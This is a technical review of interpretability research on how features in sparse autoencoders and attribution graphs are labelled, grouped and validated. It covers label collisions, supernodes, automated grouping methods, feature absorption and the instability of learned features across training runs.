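"Plural nouns" would be a fair label for three different features that Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found in the first MLP layer of Pythia-70M. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, they trained their own dictionaries on the model and traced how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. They refer to each feature by its layer, component and index, so these three are 0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829. Setting any of them on a singular noun pushes the model towards a plural verb. Number 134 seems to mark plural nouns in general, while number 47 marks nouns for living things,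 such as "dogs".

Even with the model and site fixed, the claim about Pythia fits several features, and in this case more than one of them has a strong effect. A quick gradient-based search found all three on sentences like "The man in the park". When the noun was inside a relative clause, like "dog" in "The man that the dog", the same search found only number 134. Solinsky and Pakhomov then changed the other two by realistic amounts and found that they had strong effects there as well. McCann's phrase "one of the features" suggests that a single feature is responsible and the reader doesn't know which. "One or more" would be safer. In this case, an explanation that mentioned only number 134 would be incomplete even though its index was correct.

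Other features that fit the label may have no effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that in Pythia, more features are active on plural nouns than affect the verb. McCann's point therefore matters in practice, because a second team could read about "a plural nouns feature", pick one with that label from the dictionary, switch it off and see no change. They might then conclude that the original result was wrong, when they had only tested a different feature.

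Labels that describe effects can mislead in the same way. Setting feature 4:mlp:961 by hand at the end of a phrase like "The man that the dog sees" strongly promotes plural verbs, so an annotator could reasonably label it "promotes plural verbs". But Solinsky and Pakhomov found that its normal activity follows the noun inside the clause ("dog"), so the model doesn't use it to make the main verb agree with "man". Another feature, 4:attn:429, does seem to help with agreement when other words come between the subject and the verb. The same label would fit both features, but only the second belongs in an explanation of how the model makes a verb agree with a distant subject.

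### How far the count generalises

The 722 features are not a random sample. Most came from circuits for subject-verb agreement, and the method that produced those circuits keeps features that help to distinguish singular from plural, so we would expect many plural-noun features. The two circuits for the gender-biased classifiers have 67 and 46 features, so they account for at most 16% of the collection. Marks and colleagues' full diagrams also annotate every feature separately, without merging similar ones, so each near-copy adds another repeat to the count.

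The purpose of the labels also matters. Someone explaining an agreement circuit needs to record that a feature detects plural nouns, but has no reason to add that it activates more strongly on scientific prose. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators and depend on the task.

McCann nevertheless treats the collection as a lower bound, arguing that experts wrote these labels with full access to the activation data and unlimited time for each feature. The unlimited time is doubtful, since Marks and colleagues kept their relative-clause circuits small to limit the labelling. There is also no sign that the annotators tried to make their labels unique. The collection is good evidence of what experts write when they want to explain a circuit, but it doesn't show how specific their labels could have been.

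The 70% and the 101 also depend on how many features somebody chose to label, so they are not fixed properties of these models or of English labels. Suppose that the same 235 labels, in the same proportions, covered all of the more than 600,000 features in the Pythia dictionaries. They would still supply 6.65 bits, but identifying a feature would take more than 19 bits, so the resolution would fall from 70% to about 35%. The "plural nouns" cluster would have some 84,000 members, which is implausible because most features have nothing to do with agreement.

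The ten "she" features are better evidence because they require no extrapolation. Someone who reads "the 'she' feature" and knows the model and the site still has ten features to choose from. Labelling the rest of the dictionary could only add to that number.

A writer can avoid this by printing the index beside the label. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, specifies each feature by its model, dictionary and index. It calls its labels "brief interpretability anchors", meant to help people read the tables, and warns against treating them as definitive names.

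McCann's objection therefore doesn't affect the circuits that Marks and colleagues computed, because the nodes in those are indexed features.

### Counts of labels written by machines

McCann didn't measure any machine-written labels, but predicted they would collide at least as often as human ones. McCann's reasons were that automated labellers see fewer examples of each feature, and that researchers judge their labels with scores that ignore collisions. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but two later papers contain relevant counts, and neither gives the prediction much support.

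The first is a by-product of *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which looks for features in Gemma 3 whose activity differs between good and bad summaries. The researchers found 140 such features in one dictionary and looked them up on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their automated labels. Of these, 113 had a label. Two labels, "numbers and currency" and "three", each appeared twice, and the rest appeared once. So 4 of the 113 features (3.5%) had exactly the same label as another feature, compared with 82.1% in McCann's collection.

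However, small samples can miss many shared labels. If every label in the dictionary of 16,384 features belonged to exactly six features, a random sample of 113 would contain only about two pairs with matching labels, which is the number the researchers found. The 113 features studied weren't a random sample, and 36 of them had labels about numbers or quantities, which should have made repeats more likely. Six is therefore probably too high, but the count is compatible with a dictionary in which most features share their label with several others.

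Different labels can also mean almost the same thing. The list includes "ratings and scores" and "rating scales 1-10 or 1-5", which count as distinct because the words differ. A reader who saw one of these labels in a diagram could easily think it referred to the other feature. McCann also counted only exact matches, so the human figures may miss such collisions.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, compared labels by meaning instead. For 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how similar the features' directions were and used a language model to measure how similar the labels were in meaning. Their main score rises when features with very different directions have labels with similar meanings, which they call semantic collision.

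| Source of the labels | Collision rate (%) | Average similarity of labels for distant features |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels (GPT-4o-mini) | 15.92 | 0.475 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.66 | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74 | 0.383 |

The features are the same in every row, so the differences come from the labeller. This counts against McCann's view that any labelling process will end up producing collisions. SAEExplainer is a language model that He and colleagues trained to write labels. During training, it generated several labels for a feature, a second model wrote texts to match each one, and SAEExplainer was trained to favour labels whose texts activated the feature strongly. This discourages vague labels, and more specific labels are less likely to collide, even though the procedure never compares a feature with others that its label might fit.

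For example, Neuronpedia's default labels for two features both begin "Technical terms related to", followed by web development for one and databases for the other. SAEExplainer's labels mention HTML and CSS elements for page layout for the first feature, and code that fills and migrates databases for the second. Wrong details would also make labels look more distinct, but the added detail was at least partly accurate. In the two Llama layers that He and colleagues tested, 58% and 52% of the texts written from SAEExplainer's labels activated the right feature, compared with 34% and 28% for the default labels.

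These rates aren't comparable with McCann's 82.1%. He and colleagues' score covers only features whose directions are far apart, so near-copies with the same label don't count against a labeller. If the ten "she" features are near-copies, a collection full of such cases could still get a low collision rate. A proper test of McCann's prediction would compare labels across a whole dictionary, including those of features with similar directions.

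### Benign and harmful collisions

McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless. A model may represent the same concept in several layers as it passes information along or refines it, and the repeated label is then a finding about the model. McCann calls these collisions "benign" and the others "pernicious", but leaves separating them to later work.

To make the verb agree in "The men in the park are", a model has to carry the subject's number from "men" to "park", the last word before the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov explain that a different vector represents this information in each component it passes through, although its meaning stays the same. In Williams and colleagues' terms, the vectors are different vehicles for the same content. If an annotator labels a feature at each stage "plural subject", several features will share a label, but a reader who sees them in order learns the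 route that the information takes.

A shared label is harmful when it conceals a difference that affects the explanation. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia's embeddings, we:108, that seems to respond to plural nouns for people, such as "children". Another, we:1173, had a strong effect in all four of their sets of sentences. Both fit the label "plural nouns". Someone who tested only "The child plays" and "The children play" might find the first, report it as "the plural nouns feature" and lead readers to believe that it also responds to "tables". Solinsky and Pakhomov give this as a reason not to study agreement with a single pair of sentences.

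Location is only a rough guide to whether a repeated label is benign or harmful. Repeats across layers can be harmful because the features may differ in what they respond to as well as in where they are, while repeats at one site can be benign because near-copies may be interchangeable for most purposes.

Whether a collision is harmful also depends on the label's purpose. Even the collision among the ten "she" features would be benign for a task like SHIFT, which removes every feature of a kind, but it would be harmful for a claim about just one of those features.

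A better test is to replace one feature with another from the same cluster and see whether the claim is still true. "This feature is active on plural nouns" would pass for both we:108 and we:1173, but "this feature affects agreement for all kinds of noun" would probably fail for we:108. The test requires knowing what each feature responds to and what it does in the model. McCann's analysis used only the features' labels and locations, so it can't show how many of the 593 collisions are harmful.

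## Labels as names for groups of features with one role

Some researchers use a feature label to name a role in the model's computation, and they expect several features to fill that role together. Similarly, "The jury convicted him" is about twelve people with one job, and the word "jury" doesn't need to pick out a single juror. If a claim stays true when one feature replaces another with the same label, perhaps the claim is about the group rather than either feature individually.

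So a shared label is not a defect in itself, but whoever uses it has to say which features belong to the group and needs evidence that they share a role. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) shows how this works in practice. Its results include some of the best evidence for this view and some evidence against it.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a feature circuit for a single prompt. To build these graphs, the team at the AI company Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders to replace the MLPs in two models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Even with the largest transcoder, the modified 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only half the time, on a test set that left out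 easy tokens.

For each prompt, the team therefore adds error terms, as Marks and colleagues did, so that the substitute gives exactly the model's output. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones. The direct effect of one feature on another then takes a simple form:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source feature s, w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target feature t on this prompt, and A(s→t) is the strength of the edge between them. The strengths of the edges into t add up to its total input, and t is active if this input exceeds a threshold.

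Suppose three features send edges of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 to a fourth, whose threshold is 1.5. None of the three can activate it alone, but any two can. Silencing one of them weakens the fourth feature but leaves it active, while silencing all three switches it off. An explanation that credited only one of the three would be wrong even if it gave the right index, which is the basic reason to treat them as a unit.

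The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at once.

### From features to supernodes

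One of Ameisen and colleagues' main examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to it in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter here, because the completion requires only the initial D. All three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues merge them into one supernode. Further up the graph, a supernode called "say D_" contains six features, and another called "say DA_" combines the first two letters.

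The team groups features by whatever matters for its claim, which is sometimes the kind of text that activates the features and sometimes the tokens they promote or their edges. It wants the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. The team did not score its groupings and leaves readers to judge whether they are sensible.

A supernode's label does not have to describe each of its features well. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. This feature would probably get a poor detection score if it were labeled "Michael Jordan", but it is in the group because of what it contributes on this one prompt.

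The labels that McCann counted describe single features without reference to a particular prompt. A supernode's label instead describes what a group of features does on one prompt, and the group's list of members determines which features the label covers.

To check that the groups did what the labels suggested, the team changed all the features in a supernode at once, usually to the negative of their normal values, and ran the original model with its attention patterns fixed. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as expected. On the basketball prompt, suppressing the group for "sport" or the group for Michael Jordan strongly affected the answer but affected the other group much less. This fits a graph in which the two groups contribute to the answer by separate paths. The team concluded that even imperfect labels had let them find significant structure.

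Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and its graph has separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It kept the 9 in the tens place and apparently took its last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The team warns against reading much into such numbers.

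These tests are weaker than they look. With attention fixed, an intervention is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because it measures the same linear connection that the edge records. Only effects further along the chain are a real test. The team also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They mostly checked the direction of a change rather than its size.

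In a broader check on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated each feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence for the edges. But the check doesn't use labels, so it can't show that a supernode has the right name.

### When the label misstates the role

Labels of the form "say X" seem the easiest to get right, because one can see which tokens a feature promotes. Ameisen and colleagues tested one such label by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looking for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders were even more specialised.

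The model says "during" each time, but different features fill the same "say during" role on different prompts, as we would expect if labels name roles. "The 'say during' feature" therefore refers to nothing if it means a single feature that is active whenever the model is about to say "during". Two graphs can therefore each have a "say during" supernode with different members.

A second problem is that people can give a group a plausible name for a role it doesn't have. Among the features for addition, the team found what they call lookup features. One of these, "_6 + _9", is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It feeds a later feature, "sum = _5", which is active whenever the sum ends in 5. The table shows how the two features differ.

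| Problem | "_6 + _9" active? | "sum = _5" active? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | yes | yes |
| 16 + 29 | yes | yes |
| 17 + 48 | no | yes |
| 36 + 58 | no | no |

When the researchers first labelled the features from ordinary text, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature. The mistake is easy to make because in both cases the next thing in the text is a number ending in 5. But the wrong label puts the feature at the wrong stage of the calculation. Someone who believed it would wrongly expect the model to fail on 17 + 48 without this feature, which is not active on that problem.

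The two stages are necessary because a pure sum feature can't take its input directly from the two numbers and needs something like lookup features in between. A direct input would be a sum of one contribution from each number, which we can write as g(x) + h(y). Suppose a "sum = 5" feature with this input were active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, as it should be. Taking the threshold as zero, g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) are both positive, and so is their total. The same four terms make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must be positive, and the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6.

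The team caught the error because addition is simple enough that they could run all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot exactly where each feature was active. Nobody can do this for refusals or deception, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the labelling there to be much worse.

Even a correct label may describe a role that exists only in the substitute model. A 2025 review by researchers from several labs, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, cites evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task show lookup features and no helix. The reviewers suspect that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structure. If so, the label "_6 + _9" correctly names part of the transcoder's computation but may not be a good description of the underlying model.

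### Three ways to automate the grouping

Grouping features by hand can take an experienced researcher an hour or two per graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it by clustering features by their directions or edges, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Three projects published in 2026 take different approaches but all use a prompt from the original research, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is "Austin", and the model appears to reach it through an intermediate step, "Texas", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. A good grouping should therefore contain a "Texas" group.

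The simplest approach is to sort features by their labels. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini write a short description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The model then used the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the prompt and the most likely answers to sort those features into named groups. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding those that fit to existing groups and leaving many out. A last pass merged groups that meant the same thing and dropped irrelevant ones. The procedure costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

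GPT-5 mini isn't given the graph's edges, or the layer and token where each feature is active. It groups features with similar descriptions, so it treats identical or nearly identical descriptions as evidence of a shared role.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead group neurons by cause and effect. They use the MLP neurons from their earlier study of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, though the method would also suit transcoder features. For each neuron on each prompt, they compute how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. They call these two lists of numbers an attribution profile.

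Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. Let A be the cosine similarity of their input lists and C that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on one prompt is the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

If A is 0.9 and C is 0.6, the similarity is 1.08/1.5, or 0.72. Suppose instead that both neurons respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. C is then zero after the adjustment, so the similarity is also zero, however alike the inputs are. Two neurons like these could easily both be labeled "Dallas", and a researcher who changed them together would see their effects partly cancel.

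ADAG averages the similarity over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, and a standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into 64 groups, a number the researchers chose. Language models write the labels after the groups are formed. One model describes a group's average profile, a second tries to reconstruct the profile from the description, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the best reconstruction. On groups that people had already made for the Dallas prompt, these descriptions did about as well as a human expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the expert) and better for outputs (0.81, compared with 0.65). However, the automated system made 20 attempts at each description and kept the one that scored best on this same measure.

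In the third approach, the researcher varies the prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) have a language model write four or five related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". They then record where each feature is active. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for the word "is" on the Dallas prompt. In the other sentences it is also active on "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so its label is "Say (capital)".

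Fixed rules use these patterns to assign each feature one of four roles. A feature detects a word if its activity peaks on that same content word in at least 80% of the sentences. A feature that peaks on several related words stands for a concept, and a feature whose activity spreads over the whole sentence stands for a relationship. "Say X" features peak on small words like "is" and must be in layer 7 or later. Features with the same role and name then form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

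### Coherent groups and useful ones

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with groups people had made for 15 graphs. A language model wrote a description of each group, and a judge then took two tests. In the first, the judge had to find the one member of the group among ten feature descriptions. In the second, it had to identify which five of ten texts activate members of the group.

| Groups | Correct feature found (%) | Correct texts found (%) | Average features per group |
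|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6 | 81.8 | 4.9 |
| Automated, 50 most influential features | 80.8 | 81.7 | 4.0 |
| Automated, all features | 93.4 | 83.2 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1 | 54.7 | – |
| Guessing | 10 | 50 | – |

The first test favours the automated groups because GPT-5 mini formed them by sorting the same kind of description that the judge had to match. People may have grouped features because of their edges, which would lower their groups' scores on this test. The second test is fairer because it uses the texts themselves, and on it the two kinds of group do about equally well.

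On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries, the pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step 97 times. In two of the three failures, the right features were in the graph but the pipeline missed them. In the third, the pruned graph contained none of them. This is a strong result for labels because descriptions of single features, with no information about how the features interact, were enough to find the intermediate step.

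But the hidden step in these prompts is a place, and places are easy to recognise from texts. Patel and colleagues also ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups it made had a name that described a step in the arithmetic. Most names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, and most of the rest to outputting a number. Even so, judges found the right feature 87% of the time. The groups were coherent and the labels were true, but a reader would have learned almost nothing from them about how the model adds. People made the same error on a smaller scale with "_6 + _9". Texts that activate a feature show what it responds to but not what happens next, which its role depends on.

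The same study provides some evidence on whether transcoder features are easier to label than the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues use, a question the older volunteer ratings left open. The pipeline assigned 60% of the features in the capitals graphs to groups, but only 22% of the neurons. The neuron graphs were more than three times as large, so they probably included more unimportant units, and the true difference may be smaller.

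### Testing the groups by intervention

All three projects also changed the groups and checked how the answer changed. When Patel and colleagues set the activations of the group for the intermediate step to zero, the right capital became less likely, and when they doubled them, it became more likely. This held both for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong.

The drop on its own would be weak evidence, because disrupting enough of a model's features will usually stop it giving the right answer, whatever their labels. Birardi and Paulo also tested random sets of features, with the same number in each layer as their real groups, and these suppressed the original answer 74% to 88% of the time. In three of the four kinds of question, the random sets suppressed it more often than the labelled groups did.

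A test gives stronger evidence for a label if the label predicts what the model will output instead. In ADAG, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas prompt. Ablating a group labeled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%, so the model still identified the state but no longer produced its capital. Ablating "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, as though the model could no longer identify the state as reliably. Ablating a group that seemed to suppress southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. But most of the groups had little effect on the top answers when Arora and colleagues ablated them one at a time, so the labels of those groups lack this kind of support.

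Birardi and Paulo set a harder test by trying to make the model give a particular wrong answer. They suppress the groups for one state and amplify those for another, and count a success if the second state's capital appears in the continuation. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they let the attention patterns change, so the result isn't built into the method.

For swaps to Texas from the other 49 states, the automated groups were compared with a set of 22 features that a person had grouped by hand. The automated groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. When the human labels were shuffled among the same 22 features, the experiment amplified the wrong features and no swap succeeded. Unlabelled sets of the most influential features succeeded for at most six states.

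The comparison with influential features favoured the labelled groups, which had seven attempts at each swap, one for every combination of city, state and capital groups, while the unlabelled sets had one. In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo applied the automated labels to the influential features and made the same seven attempts. These succeeded for 63% to 82% of states, depending on the size of the set. The extra attempts can't fully explain the labelled groups' advantage, because the groups with shuffled labels also had seven. The labels seem to have helped mainly by showing which features to leave alone. Across all pairs of states, amplifying the state and capital groups worked 44% of the time, and adding the city group reduced this to 32%.

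With the best combination and strength for each pair, swaps succeeded 73% of the time for states and 78% for book authors, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters. Swaps with random sets never succeeded more than 8% of the time. Some failures show that a true label can still mislead. In one swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features in the "Kansas" group seem to be about Kansas, but apparently about its cities in general.

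### From the group to its members and to other prompts

A successful test of this kind supports a claim about the group on the tested prompt, but it doesn't show that each member has the role the label describes. In the invented example, edges of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 gave the fourth feature an input of 2.7. Edges of 1.5, 1.4 and −0.2 add up to the same total, so silencing the whole group would have the same effect, even though the third feature now lowers the input while the other two raise it.

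In the swaps to Texas, the automated groups amplified an average of about 97 features per attempt and the human groups amplified four, with nearly the same success, so it is unlikely that all 97 were needed. In the swaps to Facebook's founder, however, amplifying up to ten of the most influential features never worked at any strength, while amplifying the full set of 67 did. A group's success therefore doesn't show whether a few of its features produced the effect or dozens contributed. Finding out requires ablating the features separately and in smaller combinations, and a supernode's label doesn't help predict the result.

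A test on one prompt also doesn't show that the same group has the same role on another. Contributors to the review introduced by Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. ADAG goes a little further because it forms its groups from a set of prompts, but these are all questions about capitals.

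To measure how much the groups change, Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with the one for Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento. The two graphs share 148 features, of which 119 are in a group with the same name in both graphs and 29 are not. The largest set of changes is 15 features that are in "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. Across all pairs of states, about 77% of shared features keep the same group name, 16% move to the corresponding group for the new state, and 7% move to an unrelated group. Many features aren't shared, especially in the later layers, where the graphs for two states have on average only 29% of their features in common.

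The 15 features may well have the same role on both prompts, something like "say the capital". The method could hardly have discovered this from the Dallas prompt, because the related sentences it generates there mention only one state capital, Austin. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near misses to the test sentences, and a sentence about Sacramento would have exposed the problem. "Say (Austin)" accurately names what the group does on the Dallas prompt, but it is a poor guide to what its members do on other prompts. Someone who monitored those 15 features to detect when the model was about to say "Austin" would also get an alarm when it was about to say "Sacramento".

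## Doubts that features are stable enough to be named

A supernode's label covers the features listed as its members, and each feature is listed by its index in one trained dictionary. If retraining the dictionary would produce different features, a supernode like "Say (Austin)" would have different members or might not exist. Several researchers therefore think the problem arises before labeling, because sparse autoencoders may not find stable units to label.

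### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' three base64 features are an example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found another example in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, which they describe in *A is for Absorption*. Feature 7112 is active on words that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 on words that start with a capital "L". The label "starts with L" is true of both, so splitting can produce the collisions McCann describes. Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to find and people may reasonably want either one feature or two.

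They were more worried about absorption, in which a specific feature is active in place of a general one on some of the general feature's cases. In another dictionary for the same model, feature 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of "short", is active there instead. The researchers asked the model for the first letters of words and ablated features one at a time. On "short", ablating feature 1085 did far more damage than ablating any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. So feature 1085 also carried the information that "short" starts with S.

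Training produces such gaps because they reduce the penalty on total activation. Suppose the model's activation on "short" is p + q, where p stands for "starts with S", q stands for everything else about the word, and both are unit vectors at right angles. Separate features for p and q would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction (p + q)/√2 can reproduce the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, as long as the S feature stays off. The error is zero in both cases, so the gap lowers the total loss.

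The index 6510 still identifies the feature exactly, but the label "words starting with S" is inaccurate because it doesn't mention the exception. One missing word among thousands would hardly change a detection score. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

### No basic list of features

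In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether a large enough dictionary would reach the model's basic parts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of the units divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary of features was complete by adding features from a larger one and checking whether the reconstruction of the model's activity improved. A feature that only duplicates what is already there makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information is counted twice. Many features improved it. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 has nothing similar. A larger dictionary therefore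 adds new information as well as splitting the features of a smaller one.

However, larger dictionaries don't necessarily have simpler features. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have one feature for each combination and describe the same square with "blue square" alone. The second description is sparser, so training favours it, even though the six features are simpler.

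Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four "meta-features". Those for the Albert Einstein feature included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they only partly describe the features.

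A feature can have a name even if it can be split into narrower features, and even if the dictionary that contains it leaves out others. It would be a more serious problem for naming if two equally good dictionaries of the same size contained different features.

### Training the same dictionary again

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested feature stability directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which sets a dictionary's initial weights.

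The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that paired every feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other and made the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They ran the algorithm twice, once on the features' directions and once on the weight vectors in the features' activation rules. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

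Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries from different training runs shared only 42% of their features in one comparison and 30% in another, which used dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Features without a match had lower detection scores on average, but some scored very well. One that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, so a good label doesn't mean that another training run would find the feature.

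The result depends heavily on the kind of dictionary. In an appendix, Leask and colleagues report that 94% of features had a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. Their dictionaries were smaller, and their test compared only directions. They also used the older design, which penalizes total activation, and Paulo and Belrose too found that design more stable. Many newer dictionaries instead use TopK, which keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.

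Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed picture. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary had a match in the others, again with a threshold of 0.7 but comparing only directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared other designs:

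| Design | Features active per token | Variance explained (%) | Stable features (%) | Unstable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary trained for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

In this comparison, the designs that reconstruct the activity better have fewer stable features. But even with TopK, about half of the features reappear almost every time, so features are not in general accidents of training.

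The unstable features also matter less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. Their labels tend to be about fragments of words, capitals and punctuation, while those of stable features more often describe phrases, grammatical roles and meanings. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable with an accuracy of 0.88, so a label carries some information about whether its feature would survive retraining.

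Gerasimov and colleagues also offer an explanation for much of the instability. The unstable features of different dictionaries mostly lie within the same limited region of the space of activations, and each dictionary seems to divide that region differently, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same floor and still locate every point. In a simulation with 100 known features, 20 lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. Where it does, a label could name the region, but a label for a single feature would describe one dictionary's way of dividing it.

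More training makes features more stable, but only up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference dictionary. With 50 million, 29% did. A dictionary can therefore seem finished when judged by reconstruction, the usual measure, while most of its features are still changing. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

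### Good labels without good features

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good label shows that a feature reflects something the model has learned, even if it doesn't show that the feature is stable. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, so that the models had learned nothing, and trained dictionaries on them. They then labelled a sample of features and scored the labels with a variant of the detection score in which the judge decides whether the right tokens are marked in a text.

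In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that fed the model new random noise for every occurrence of a token, so a lenient judge alone does not explain the result. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity, and a dictionary can find that pattern. A label such as "the word 'short'" would then correctly describe the input, but not anything the network had learned to do with it.

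In random networks, the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that average scores don't reflect this difference, and they don't claim that dictionaries of trained models fail to find anything real. Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than these scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although detection scores could still be high.

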